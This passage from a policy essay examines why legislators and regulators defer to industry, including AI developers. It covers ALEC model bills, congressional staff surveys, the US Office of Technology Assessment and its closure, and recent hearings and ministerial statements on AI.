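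Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that these correlations cannot show what the same legislators would have done with more staff. He has data for only one year and no comparable group on the left to compare with ALEC. Committee leaders also tend to know more about their subjects than newcomers do, and their reputations are probably more secure. Both differences matter for the embarrassment hypothesis. The study did not measure how competent legislators felt, so it cannot distinguish a newcomer who copied an ALEC bill to hide that she could not draft one from a newcomer who was merely busy.

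Legislators' own explanations mostly favour thin staffing. Gene Whisnant, a state representative in Oregon, called ALEC a great resource and described his staff as his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week when the legislature was not sitting. Patrick Hope, a Virginia Democrat, trying to explain why even progressive colleagues had sponsored ALEC bills, said "we don't know what we don't know". Legislators in that position lack expertise but don't feel incompetent, at least on that bill, so they have nothing to conceal. The former Wisconsin governor Tommy Thompson recalled that he used to take ideas home from ALEC meetings, disguise them a little and declare them his own. He was hiding where the ideas came from, but he seems to have understood and liked them.

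Copying was common well beyond 1995. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked model bills with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They estimate that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from these models. These figures don't measure deference, because a legislator may copy a model bill after reading it closely, testing its claims and deciding that it suits her state.

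Better-staffed legislatures may also be open to other kinds of influence. The political scientist Lynda Powell has argued that interest groups have more influence in professional legislatures because seats there are worth more and campaigns for them cost more. If a state hired more legislative staff, its legislators might then copy fewer bills but give more attention to donors.

### Congressional staff who misjudge their constituents

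More staff will not make officials independent if the staff themselves get a distorted picture. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) compared senior congressional aides' estimates of how many constituents supported five well-known policies with estimates from large opinion surveys. The 2016 survey of aides drew 101 responses from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%.

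The aides often badly misjudged their constituents' opinions. Of those who answered, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides tended to assume that constituents shared their views. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors, while years of experience in Congress made no difference.

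The survey included two experiments on how groups might affect aides' thinking. In one, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% of aides thought them at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a citizens' group. Only 17 to 36 aides saw each version.

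The other experiment asked a sensitive question indirectly. Aides counted how many kinds of people on a list had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. Half saw a list of four kinds, including a representative of a business, and the other half saw the same list plus a group that had donated to their member's campaign. The average count was 2.84 for the short list and 3.30 for the long one, which implies that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective from talking to a donor. With so few respondents, the margin of error runs from below zero to 98%. A new perspective may also come from a good argument rather than the donation.

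These results concern public opinion, which an aide can misjudge even if she has no trouble with technical language. They still matter here because embarrassment isn't needed to explain the errors. An aide who hears far more from businesses than from voters can be entirely confident and still be wrong. Hiring more aides like her would give a legislator more time for policy but wouldn't correct the mistake.

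### Too little information, or too much

Economists have also worked out how a regulator could come to rely on a company even without donations, threats or concern for her career. *A Theory of Soft Capture*, by Per Agrell and Axel Gautier, describes a government that asks a regulator to find out what kind of company it is dealing with, which only the company knows. The regulator can pay to investigate, or she can pass on a less accurate report that the company supplies for free.

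Suppose a regulator has to judge whether an AI model is dangerous. Her own tests would be right 90% of the time but would use half her annual budget, while the developer's free report is right 70% of the time. If she forwards the report instead of running her own tests, she saves the money for other work, and the developer gains because the government is less able to tell dangerous models from safe ones. Their interests coincide at the public's expense, even though the company has done her no favour in exchange for leniency.

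This regulator may know exactly how weak the report is. Unlike the regulator in Hakenes and Schnabel's model, she relies on the company to save money, so cheaper tests would help her but a chance to ask questions in private would not. *Rethinking regulatory capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2012) uses the American workplace safety agency as an illustration, but one case can only show that the mechanism is plausible.

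A company can also gain by supplying too much information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described this in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), where she developed the idea of information capture that Tran and colleagues apply to AI. American agencies have to respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they ignore a serious objection. So companies have good reason to submit everything they can think of, and they face little penalty for length. The agency's staff have to work through it all, and even able and confident officials would eventually run out of time. Public interest groups with few experts may drop out.

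*Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty 2013) describes three proposals for dealing with the complexity of the finance industry after the 2007 crisis: break up or restructure the industry, interfere as little as possible, or leave its basic structure alone and give regulators more staff and powers. The Dodd-Frank reforms largely took the third approach, which assumes that an agency can build enough capacity to check what firms tell it. If it can't, its staff will depend on the firms whether or not they feel embarrassed about their lack of expertise.

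### An industry that grows faster than officials can learn

Officials may also fail to regulate an industry that they have come to understand. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes AI policy as a race. The government cannot write good rules at first because nobody knows what harm the technology will do, and people learn this mainly by using the technology. But the industry and its political power grow with that use, so officials may no longer be able to pass the rule they want by the time they know what it is.

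In his account, an industry's political power depends on how many voters work in its firms and supply chains, where those voters are, how much the public sympathizes with it and how much money it can spend. He cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections, as a warning. He suggests assigning authority over AI to a particular agency early, or shaping the industry so that the firms with the most money are separate from those with the most jobs and public goodwill.

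He also hopes that firms with conflicting interests will reveal what they know as they lobby against each other, letting officials test one developer's claims against another's. There is some reason to doubt this, since he and Li found in earlier work that it becomes harder to get AI firms to disclose what they know about potential harms as market competition increases.

If embarrassment is the main problem, officials should become more independent as they learn about AI. Callander's chapter, which presents an argument but no data of its own, implies that they may instead defer more often over time even as they understand more, because the companies will have become too powerful to refuse.

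### Predictions that separate the explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts in five situations. The thin-staffing column includes soft capture and floods of information because they also work through officials' limited time and money.

| Situation | Embarrassment | Lobbying and money | Thin staffing | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can ask questions in private, with the same knowledge, staff and lobbying | Deference falls | No change | No change | The Karnataka experiment, on villagers' requests for help |
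| The advice comes from an expert with no lobbyists or money | Officials still defer | Little deference | Officials defer if the advice saves them work | Hall and Deardorff, on access only |
| The office hires more staff | Deference falls only if officials are willing to ask them | Less need for lobbyists' help, but donations still count | Deference falls | Hertel-Fernandez, correlations only |
| Two officials know the same amount, but one feels less competent | She defers more | No difference | No difference | Not measured in these studies |
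| Officials learn more while the industry grows | Deference falls | Companies get their way more often | Depends on workload | Callander, theory only |

In the most revealing test, researchers would give two similar groups of officials the same claim from the same developer, let only one group submit questions anonymously, and record how many in each group checked the claim before accepting it. Lobbying and thin staffing would not explain a difference between the groups. The Karnataka experiment is similar, but it measured whether villagers asked for help, not whether they deferred to anyone.

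Officials' treatment of experts without lobbyists can only partly separate felt incompetence from the rival explanations. If officials also accept a university professor's claims without testing them, donations cannot be the reason, but the officials may have been busy or impressed by the professor's standing. Hall and Deardorff observe that legislators make time for groups with no money. This shows that money is not necessary for access, but not whether legislators accept what those groups tell them.

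Results on extra staff could mislead in a similar way. Hertel-Fernandez's comparisons come closest to testing whether staff reduce deference, and they suggest that staff do. But a new assistant also gives an embarrassed official someone to ask in private, so deference could fall after an office hires staff even if embarrassment had caused the deference. It would be more informative to find an office that hired several capable people and still accepted developers' claims without testing them, because thin staffing could not explain that.

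### Causes that reinforce each other

In most offices these explanations probably operate together, though they compete as accounts of a single decision. A legislator with two assistants has a wider expertise gap than one with ten, and fewer colleagues to whom she can safely admit it. Lobbyists can then offer her privacy as well as free labour. In the early 1990s, ALEC claimed to answer 100 to 200 research requests from state legislators a month, often within hours. A legislator could ask ALEC a basic question without anyone in her own chamber hearing it, though the answer came from an organisation that companies funded. A flood of technical comments similarly uses up an official's time and gives her more material that she may not want to admit she cannot follow.

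It is hard to say how much thin staffing and felt incompetence each contribute to deference if an official tests a claim only when she has time to check it and is willing to ask about it. Suppose she has time for half of all claims and is willing to ask about half, and the two are unrelated. She then tests a quarter of the claims and defers on the rest. If she either gets enough time for every claim or loses her fear of asking, but not both, she defers on half. With both changes, she tests every claim. Either change alone reduces deference by 25 percentage points, but both together reduce it by 75.

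An experiment could miss real embarrassment if officials also lack time. An official with no time to check claims would act the same even if she could ask questions privately, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that she had never been embarrassed. The test is therefore fairest in an office where people have time to check claims but do not.

### Why lobbying totals cannot settle the question

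Disclosed figures on lobbying spending and meetings do not show why officials act as they do, though people often cite them as proof that lobbying is the explanation. Mosk reports that between December 2019 and September 2020, the European Commissioner responsible for finance, his staff and the senior official in the finance department disclosed 240 meetings with interest groups. Banks, other financial firms and their associations accounted for 55% of them, and consumer groups for 4%. Officials could have produced this imbalance by returning favours, by learning from specialists and checking what they heard, or by agreeing with arguments they did not understand.

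A correlation between lobbying and favourable votes would not show that lobbying caused the votes. If lobbyists mainly help their allies, legislators who meet them most often will vote their way most often, even if the meetings change nobody's mind. Lobbying could also change votes without producing a correlation, because companies may lobby hardest when they expect to lose.

The embarrassment hypothesis does not clearly predict how much a company will spend on lobbying in total. If officials are reluctant to question a company, each meeting achieves more. The company may then pay for more meetings, or it may find that a few are enough and spend very little.

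## The US Office of Technology Assessment and its closure

If legislators defer because they have too few experts of their own, giving them more should make them defer less. The United States Congress tried this by creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies for its committees. It closed the office in 1995. This was the longest experiment of its kind in Congress, but it had no control group and was not designed to measure deference.

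### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s Congress was voting large sums for spaceflight and other research that few members understood. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, told a hearing in 1963, "We have to take a great deal on faith. We are not scientists." The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes him and several colleagues who made the same complaint. Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees often got expert advice from the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Critics now make a similar objection about AI developers, though in the 1960s the interested party was usually a government agency.

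Members of Congress spoke openly about feeling that they lacked technical expertise. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) quotes Charles Mosher, the senior Republican on the science subcommittee, who said in 1966 that watching a colleague with a doctorate question expert witnesses had been "a revelation to me". In the 1972 debate on the new office, Mosher said that the executive's experts left Congress "outmanned and outgunned", and that members needed to be "much more sure of ourselves" to ask sharper questions. James Symington, a Democrat, had told a hearing in 1970 that Congress had tended simply to go along with the administration's proposals.

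Between them, Mosher and Symington connected felt incompetence, weak questioning and deference, which make up most of the embarrassment hypothesis. The hypothesis also involves concealment, whereas these members admitted their ignorance on the record. But they were asking for more staff, and saying that Congress lacks scientists reveals almost nothing about any one member. Mosher could say it without hurting his reputation and still have been unwilling to interrupt a witness to ask what a word meant.

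Opponents worried that the office would hold back industry, and some called the idea "technology arrestment". Others thought existing agencies could do the work for less. Members wanted advice that the executive could not control, and Jack Brooks of Texas persuaded the House to remove the president's appointees from the governing board. The House passed the bill only after that change, by 256 votes to 118.

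### How the office worked

Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on the final version of the board. Full assessments began with a request from a committee chair, the board or the office's director. The budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. In the office's last decade Congress capped its staff at 143, although it used many contractors.

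*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes a typical study. A team of about three people wrote it with help from contractors. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labour and consumers usually met three times to criticise the work, and as many as 100 outsiders might review the draft. The finished report was 200 to 300 pages long and cost about $500,000. Companies could therefore supply information and object to findings but could not veto them, so the office relied on industry without deferring to it, at least when the process worked.

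The office's reports normally set out several options without choosing one. Many of the staff believed the law required this, but it did not, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review of 18 reports. Seven of the 18 made explicit or implicit recommendations. A list of options lets legislators use the office's analysis without adopting its preferences, but they still have to trust the analysis. About eight of the reports, however, contained little or no analysis of the options they listed, and project directors most often said they had developed the options by brainstorming or "sitting and thinking".

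The review also found that reports took 24 months on average, as long as a term in the House. Most of the congressional staff the reviewers interviewed usually had time to read only the summary. An office of experts does not solve the problem of thin staffing if nobody in a member's own office has time to read its reports.

### Missile defence

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", is the best test of whether members of Congress used the office to challenge claims they could not have judged alone. In 1983 President Reagan proposed to make nuclear weapons obsolete by shooting down Soviet missiles, partly with lasers and other beam weapons in space. Congress had to decide each year how much to spend on the programme. Much of the evidence was secret, and most of the people who had it worked on SDI.

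The office hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study beam weapons. He had a higher security clearance than the personal aides of any member of Congress, and he spent three days at Livermore, a government weapons laboratory, where scientists briefed him on an X-ray laser. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to be "the basis of public expectation or national policy".

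Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, had asked the office to publish the paper before a hearing in April 1984. Pressler released it the day before the hearing and cited it as proof that there was "little or no hope" of beam weapons ending the nuclear threat. He had no training in physics, and without the office he could hardly have contradicted the technical hopes of a president from his own party.

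Pressler may not have tested Carter's argument and may simply have deferred to him instead of the Pentagon. But Congress now had a second expert opinion from someone who did not run the programme, and the Pentagon had to answer it. In June the deputy defense secretary asked the office to withdraw the paper, citing technical errors. The director, John Gibbons, consulted three outside experts, who advised him to keep it, and he did. Warner objects that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence and that scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had also found fault with the paper. However, *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player* (Reppert, 1988) quotes the office's Peter Sharfman as saying that the main findings of the office's paper were by then "the conventional wisdom", though Sharfman had managed the work and so was not a neutral judge.

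Congress then passed a law ordering a fuller study, and asked whether anyone could write the software that SDI needed. The advisory panel included executives from the defence contractors Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas as well as prominent critics of SDI. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found that, on optimistic assumptions, a first system might be ready between 1995 and 2000 and might destroy between a few and "a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads. It also found that the organisation running SDI had not seriously studied what would happen if the Soviet Union put a comparable system into space. A senator could ask about that at a hearing without knowing any physics, and supplying such questions may be the most useful thing an office of this kind can do.

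Even with independent experts, Congress still depended partly on the executive. The office delivered the classified version of its "Star Wars" report in August 1987, but the public version did not appear until the following May, and it lacked the last three chapters because the Defense Department would not agree to their release. *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, in the Los Angeles Times, would also have left a member of Congress who read only the newspaper more certain of failure than the analysts were. It reported the office's conclusion as being that the system "likely would" fail catastrophically the first time it was used, whereas the report had described a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously.

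Congress resisted the administration's requests, cutting the one for 1987 from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, as Scribner reports in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*. The cut came after Carter's paper and another report by the office in 1985, but before the 1988 study. Scribner mentions studies by several groups of scientists, and anger in Congress over how the administration was reinterpreting a missile treaty with the Soviet Union. The office gave sceptical members better arguments, but nobody has shown how many members it made sceptical. Its help may have made allies more effective, much as lobbyists' help does in Hall and Deardorff's theory.

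### Why the office stayed neutral

The office had learned to be careful even before the SDI dispute. In 1977 Representative Marjorie Holt resigned from the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated it. Board members had their own aides working inside the office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). The second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of study priorities and stayed barely a year. Gibbons, who took over in 1979, focused on what committees asked for and tried to stay out of partisan fights.

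The political scientist Bruce Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the office was cautious because it served so many people. A president's adviser answers to one person, who may value loyalty above candour, while an agency of Congress answers to many committees and both parties, and its current opponents may control its budget after the next election. Its experts survive by being of some use to everyone. On this account, the office was neutral because that was the safest strategy, whatever its staff privately thought.

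This strategy won the office respect but few committed defenders. *The Political Economy of Expertise* (Cato Unbound, 2019) quotes Bimber's observation that OTA's contribution to policy was less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of its sister agencies. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, has to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a committee approves, while no committee had to consult OTA. George Brown, a board member, thought OTA should at least be able to recommend the best option, which would have made it more useful to some members of Congress but given others a reason to attack it.

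### The closure in 1995

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 after promising, among other things, to shrink Congress's own staff. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's budget, proposed to stop funding the office. He admitted that it had "done a good job" but said that the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, and the Library of Congress's research service could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye disagreed, asking how many of his colleagues could fully grasp highly scientific information and identify the relevant questions. Representative Amo Houghton tried to move most of the office into the research service, cutting 50 of its 190 jobs and reducing its budget from $22 million to $15 million. Senate appropriators thought the merger would harm the research service, and the plan did not become law.

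Critics had other complaints. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, later wrote that the office's reports often came well after the decisions had been made. Some Republicans thought it was biased towards Democrats, and Senator Jesse Helms had called its work on SDI "pernicious and distorted". The Federation of American Scientists blames the closure on too few members of Congress using the office.

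These explanations are compatible. A party that had promised cuts could easily close a small agency that many members seldom used and some distrusted. None of this shows that Congress closed it to help industry. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, describes the closure as advancing "deference to private industry", but that claim about its effect needs evidence from the years that followed.

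### Whether reliance on industry rose

Moran notes that six of the largest technology companies together now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Without a comparable figure for 1994, this is not evidence that reliance on industry rose, and the companies have also grown enormously since then. After the office closed, Congress turned more often to the National Academies, a private body of eminent scientists that advises the government, but its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level. Members may not have missed the office much, or they may have turned to sources that leave fewer records, such as lobbyists.

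The wider cuts make it even harder to isolate the effect of the closure. A 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration found that the number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. Hearings, where members and staff learn much of what they know about a subject, fell by 63% between 1979–80 and 2015–16. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) reports that since 1985 House committees had lost 50% of their staff, Senate committees 20%, the Government Accountability Office 41% and the Congressional Research Service 29%. If a committee relied more on companies in 2005 than in 1990, the cause could be the loss of its own staff, the closure of the office, or both.

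A researcher could try to separate the effect of the office's closure from that of the staff cuts by comparing committees that had often requested its studies with committees that rarely had. If both groups lost similar numbers of staff, but the frequent requesters afterwards copied more of their bills or questions from industry, the closure would be a plausible cause. Neither Moran nor the Congressional Research Service offers such a comparison, so the claim that the closure increased reliance on industry is plausible but unproven.

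This history is evidence about capacity but provides very little evidence about embarrassment. The office supplied knowledge, saved members' staff some work and gave members somewhere other than the executive or a company to take questions. If members deferred less while it existed, any of these could be the reason. The weak demand is also ambiguous, because members who were ashamed of not understanding a subject might have stayed away, but so might members who were busy or thought they already understood it.

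### The auditor's technology team

Congress soon began to rebuild some of what it had closed. It gave the General Accounting Office, since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), up to $500,000 for a trial assessment, which appeared in 2002 and covered biometric border checks. GAO had published 16 assessments by April 2020. In 2019, at Congress's request, it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff and plans to grow to between 100 and 140.

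Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) describes the older office's fate as a shadow over the new team. The team is better protected because it is part of GAO, an auditor Congress could hardly do without. GAO had 3,250 employees and a budget of $589 million in 2019, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. But Mosher had argued in 1972 that auditors were wrong for this work because they examine programmes "after the fact", whereas members need to know what a technology will do before they vote on it. The team has to learn to assess technologies in advance while working in an agency that mostly reviews past programmes.

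The 2019 study recommended strengthening GAO and the research service, and adding a small office under a science adviser to Congress. The American Institute of Physics reported that people interviewed for the study also wanted a standing roster of experts they could contact, and there was unmet demand for personal advice. Someone embarrassed by a basic question may well prefer a phone call to a 300-page report, but so may someone short of time.

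### A British office that survived

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology opened in 1989, at first funded by donations, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. It is best known for four-page briefings, which outside experts review before publication. Like OTA, it has a board that includes politicians from both chambers, and it does not recommend policies, so neutrality alone does not make such an office fail. The British office is smaller and cheaper, and its briefings are short enough to read on the way to a debate. It also serves a parliament in which the government normally has a majority in the lower house, so it is less likely to be caught between a legislature and an executive controlled by rival parties. Its survival shows that members value it enough to fund it, but does not show that they question companies any harder.

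### Proposals to bring the office back

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen OTA just by funding it and appointing a board. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. AI has since given supporters a stronger argument. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) reports that lobbyists for AI companies are circulating draft bills in Congress. It also quotes Representative Sam Liccardo as saying that "we need to dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress".

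Opponents of reviving the office can repeat the complaints of 1995, and the charge of duplication is stronger now that GAO has its own team. R Street found lingering doubts, particularly among conservatives, about the old office's methods and political baggage. Michael McCord, who worked on the 2019 study, said it was a serious question whether support for a new office would last, since Congress had chosen for 25 years not to revive the old one.

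On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to replace OTA with a Congressional Office of Technology. In U.S. Representative Don Beyer's press release, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Sean Casten, one of the sponsors, said he was confident in his ability to evaluate energy technologies but could not claim the same expertise on cybersecurity. Like Miller in 1963, Casten admitted a limit in order to argue for more help, and he did so only after naming a subject he knew.

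Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the bill specified no funding and had about two months to pass before the congressional session ended. The bill would require the new office to answer questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint about delay. The office's staff could include scientists and engineers on leave for up to a year from universities, research groups or industry. An engineer on leave from an AI developer would know the technology well, but she would be assessing an industry she expected to return to, which could lead to the cultural capture that Kwak described in banking.

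The two-week rule might also help members who are embarrassed, if they can ask in confidence without having to go through a committee chair. If the office kept anonymous counts of the questions it received, researchers could compare them with the questions members ask at public hearings. If members asked many more elementary questions in private than in public, that would be the first real sign from Congress that they hide what they do not understand.

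## How officials have dealt with AI developers since 2023

Nobody has compared the questions officials ask about AI in private with those they ask in public. The evidence on how they treat AI developers comes from interviews, news reports, transcripts and the rules that legislatures have passed or blocked. Most of it records what officials said openly, while the embarrassment hypothesis concerns what they keep to themselves. In each episode, embarrassment therefore has to be weighed against the simpler explanations that the official had a practical reason to please the company or admired the people who run it.

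### What people close to AI policy describe

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Experts named agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions officials consider) in 15 interviews. They named advocacy in 13, information management (mostly withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones) in 9, and status in 7. Only one expert mentioned flooding officials with information.

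The list included status and social ties but not embarrassment. Experts could add their own items, and the paper does not report that anyone added embarrassment. This is only slight evidence against the hypothesis, because just two of the interviewees were current or former congressional staffers. Most of the others worked at universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and they may know that a meeting took place without knowing who lost track of the discussion.

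The former staffer came closest to describing felt incompetence. This person said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and that arguing with them is like disputing strategy with the military, which knows the statistics better and can always produce more: "it feels like you're just losing." Wei and colleagues cite Hakenes and Schnabel's model and warn that such arguments could force governments to defer to the industry's information. But the people the staffer described do argue with companies and lose, so they may need better statistics more than the courage to ask questions.

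Information management is also a separate problem from embarrassment, because an official who is not embarrassed to ask a question may still get no answer. The experts' examples included OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, and companies' silence about their training data.

One expert at a technical research organisation said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as "old" and promote "the builders", who supposedly don't worry about AI because they really understand it. This argument could be very persuasive to an official who feels incompetent. If she believes that people who understand AI don't fear it, she will see her own worry as a sign that she doesn't understand it, which gives her a reason to keep quiet. The argument could be just as persuasive to a confident official who thinks highly of engineers.

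The other remarks about status point to admiration. An employee of a European think tank said that elected officials may echo executives' views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Officials could do this without being confused about the technology. No interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought bank regulators had identified with finance. That may be because AI had so few regulators. At the time of the interviews, nobody was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

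Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, although many were uneasy about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors.

### Counting capture in news articles

Birhane and colleagues tried to measure how often the press reports such tactics. They divided capture into 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, private meetings and "hyping technologies", and two annotators checked each of 100 news articles for them. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

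The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they had shared but only 3% of those from Reuters. Neither figure shows how common lobbying is, because a news agency seldom hears about an ordinary meeting. The categories also required a lot of judgement. Working separately, the two annotators chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for another 44, and none of the same for 35. They settled the final labels by discussion, which catches oversights but makes the total of 249 instances less reliable than it looks.

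The researchers also recorded the arguments that articles reported in defence of industry's position. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15). A rarer argument was that lawmakers misunderstand the technology and that companies are "better placed to uncover problems". Its rarity may mean that companies have not found that making officials feel ignorant works well, or that they prefer to make the argument in private, where reporters will not hear it.

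One of the 27 mechanisms is "government adopting industry framing", which covers officials who repeat industry's positions and play down others. An article can show that a minister repeated a company's argument, but not whether he did so out of deference. He may have checked the argument first, believed it for years or not understood it. Coding articles this way can show which arguments spread and when, and it could help researchers choose officials to interview.

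### A senator asks for a regulator

In May 2023 a U.S. Senate committee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry. Altman proposed a new agency to license powerful AI models. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator John Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself. "I love my current job," Altman replied. Kennedy asked whether anyone else would be qualified, and Altman offered to send recommendations.

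Kennedy seemed less deferential in the rest of his questioning. Taken alone, his invitation to the head of a company to run its regulator, or at least to suggest who should, looks like extreme deference. But he began by asking the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, and that this might not stop them from regulating it in a harmful way. He asked for two or three reforms "in plain English". When Montgomery recommended transparency, he asked what she meant by it, and when she mentioned governance, he asked "Governance by whom?" and then "Which rules?" He told Marcus that he was not sure he agreed with him about safety reviews.

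Kennedy asked these elementary questions in a public hearing, though an embarrassed official would be expected to avoid them. His admission of ignorance covered "many Members" and did not mention himself, so it did him little harm. Hardly anyone expects a senator to be an AI engineer, so he also had little to lose by asking. This fits the results from the Karnataka villages, where people whose ability was in doubt had the most to lose.

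The job offer might have reflected admiration or strategy. Kennedy then immediately asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, which suggests that he was probing Altman's motives. He may also have been joking, as the transcript records laughter. He did not question the content of Altman's proposals, which included tests of whether an AI model can copy itself and escape, but asked Altman to send him the details. That request could have led to either deference or checking, depending on what his office did with the details.

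Another senator, Mazie Hirono, said she could not envision a licensing scheme that would cover so vast a technology. Altman gave the example of labelling AI-generated images, and she pointed out that this did not require licences. He agreed and said he wanted licences for much more powerful systems in the future. Hirono got Altman to narrow his claim by asking what the proposal was for, which required no knowledge of computer science, and she then accepted the narrower version.

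Marcus said repeatedly that he was not an expert on international bodies or regulatory design. An AI researcher can say this freely because his reputation does not depend on that expertise.

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing about competition with China. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential" and reported little pushback. "Deferential" here refers to their manners. Senators who want American companies to beat Chinese ones have a reason to be pleasant to the head of an American one, whether or not they understand his product. They could also be polite at the hearing and still have their staff check his figures.

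### Humility in Whitehall

In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, seemed to make deference a policy. He told The Times that he could not sit in his Whitehall office and "instruct that world to do what I want it to do" (quoted in Harding, 2024, *Play nicely or get tough?*). The companies were outspending the whole British state on innovation, he said, so "let's just act with a bit of sense of humility." He said the government would have to treat them with the "statecraft" it had previously kept for dealing with other countries.

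Kyle cited the companies' power and did not suggest that they understood the technology better than he did. A minister with a doctorate in machine learning could have given the same reason. Strategy is therefore the best explanation, and even a weak strategy need not come from embarrassment. The remark is also only partly about AI, since it referred to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, and Harding's article concerns the regulation of social media.

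Kyle did speak humbly about his knowledge that month, but to a House of Lords committee. According to a UK Parliament transcript, he told its members that they had "a lot more experience than me" in many of the areas under discussion, and that he approached such sessions "with a sense of humility". He was a new minister being courteous to the people who would scrutinise him, and if he felt incompetent, he was not hiding it from them.

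*Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London* (Kyle, 2025) is better evidence of admiration. He recalled officials telling him that a government app would take more than five years, and replying that he was sure Google and others did not take that long. He refused to apologise for meeting technology companies 28 times in six months, because "that is the job". He described this as about twice a week, but it is closer to once. In the same speech he announced an agreement with Google on public services.

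Kyle clearly admired how Google works, but the speech does not show that he accepted what the company told him without testing it. He presented himself as a negotiator for the taxpayer and complained that a few technology companies with old government contracts were "taking liberties with the public sector". He could also admire how fast Google makes software without accepting its judgement about the dangers of AI. If he did accept the company's claims untested, admiration would be a likelier cause than embarrassment.

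Paul Scully, a junior technology minister from 2022 to 2023, recalls a tweet that asked whether he even knew what SaaS was (software as a service, or software that customers rent over the internet). In the Institute for Government's *Paul Scully*, an interview about his time in office, he says his answer was "So what? It doesn't matter, don't care", because good leaders have people around them who handle the detail. According to the hypothesis, officials fear an audience ready to mock their ignorance. Scully had such an audience and claims it had no effect on him, though he may have minded more at the time than he does in retrospect.

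Scully was not in awe of executives either, and said of the head of one large platform that he "wouldn't want him running anything". But when the government was preparing a bill to limit the market power of the largest technology companies, the prime minister's office took over the discussions with them and left Scully to deal with the businesses they had harmed. He was happy to ask basic questions, but could not put them to companies he did not meet.

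Prime Minister Rishi Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage during Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Chatham House saw in the event a world where "leaders of states seem to come to [technology executives] for solutions", and Harding calls the interview "adulatory". Admiration explains it far better than embarrassment does, since a politician anxious about his technical knowledge would probably not choose to discuss technology with Musk in front of an audience. The interview may also have been strategic, if Sunak hoped to attract investment.

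### Deference to technologists in general

Mittelsteadt (2023), a computer scientist, argues in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that American officials defer to technologists of every kind. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, published the paper. He objects that governments hand AI policy to people who understand how the technology works but have no special knowledge of labour markets, copyright, schools or hospitals. If he is right, lobbying and money are not the whole explanation, because they would lead officials to defer to companies but not to independent experts.

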